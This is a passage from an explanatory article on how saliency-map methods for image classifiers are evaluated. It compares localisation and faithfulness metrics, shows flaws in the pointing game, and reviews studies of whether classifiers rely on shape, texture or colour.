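The pool versions match objects better on both overlap measures, while the single-classifier versions do better on the measure that uses the classifier's output. Filling in the removed areas had a similar effect in a later experiment. With the best completion network, the saliency metric for a single classifier improved from 0.04 to −0.03, but the localisation error rose from 36.1% to 39.6%.

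The saliency metric is also flawed, since a fixed central region covering half of every picture scored −0.09, better than all four versions in the table. That region's localisation error was 68.1%. Halving the area lowers the metric by 0.69. The whole picture scored 0.44, so the loss of confidence from cropping to the centre must have raised it by only about 0.16. Part of the single-classifier versions' advantage may therefore come from smaller boxes rather than from a better account of the classifier.

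Remove-and-retrain gave the opposite ranking, because removing the pool version's regions hurt the performance of newly trained networks more. One would expect this from masks that mark whatever any classifier could use, but it does not make them better explanations of the original classifier.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) tested its methods with some settings chosen for localisation and others for faithfulness. On VGG-16, one version chosen for each aim did about as well in the pointing game as Grad-CAM++, the best established method, with no significant difference. So the two aims need not conflict. Gairola and colleagues also improved both localisation and deletion results by changing the training loss. In other comparisons, methods ranked differently on the two aims. Score-CAM, for example, overlapped best with the animals' masks but did worse in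 deletion and insertion tests.

The ranking by overlap also depends on details unrelated to the classifier. *Playing the network backward* shows this for the pointing game in Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations. This version of the game counts a hit if any of the brightest pixels lies on the object. A map with one value per 16 × 16 patch has at least 256 pixels tied for brightest. If 26 of them lie on the object, the map scores a hit, although a pixel picked at random from the patch would hit only 10% of the time.

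Picking one of the brightest pixels at random removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that score whole superpixels. Averaging every map over the same 16 × 16 cells moved the leading methods closer together. Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation led on ResNet-50, while two versions of relevance propagation led on the transformer ViT-B/16, so a ranking for one network may not hold for another.

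### Does a map of contours mean that the classifier uses shape?

A map can trace a cat's outline even if the classifier does not recognise cats by their shape. In the six-pixel network, the contrast filter gives a score of 1 both for an object three pixels wide (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and for one a single pixel wide (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The gradient marks the object's border in the first picture, but the score does not depend on the object's width.

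In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether real networks rely on shape or texture, using cue-conflict images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did so only about 22% of the time. The same architecture chose the shape about 81% of the time when it was trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of different artworks. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training pictures.

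In the same year, Brendel and Bethge showed that a classifier can perform well without using overall shape. Their BagNets score small patches separately and average the results. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the correct label was among the network's top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. Averaging discards the positions of the patches, so a BagNet's output doesn't depend on whether a cat's ear is above its eye or below its tail. Its gradient can still follow the cat's outline, because each patch may contain a piece of edge that counts as evidence.

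More recent studies alter one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. To test how much their tumour detectors relied on each cue, Oh and colleagues shuffled square pieces of the images to disrupt shape, blurred the images to remove texture, and varied the channels to disturb colour. They then measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. For the infrared networks, colour accounted for 79% of the total response, shape for 20% and texture for 1%. For the networks trained on stained tissue, each cue accounted for more than 20%.

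These categories overlap, because blurring also softens outlines and shuffling creates new edges between the squares. Oh and colleagues therefore also removed one band of spatial frequencies at a time. More than 70% of the infrared networks' response came from the lowest frequencies, which carry only broad gradients. The researchers conclude that any shape information these networks used was probably coarse and did not include edges. For stained tissue, 51% of the response came from the highest frequencies, which contain both edges and texture, so this test does not separate outlines from surface detail either.

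Reliance on texture is not necessarily a fault. Oh and colleagues cite work by Qiu and colleagues in which texture helped networks classify animals, while shape was more robust for man-made objects. To find out what the contours on a cat's map mean, a researcher can replace the cat's fur without changing its outline, then scramble the outline but keep the fur. If only the change of fur alters the label, the classifier is using the fur, even if the map closely follows the cat's outline.
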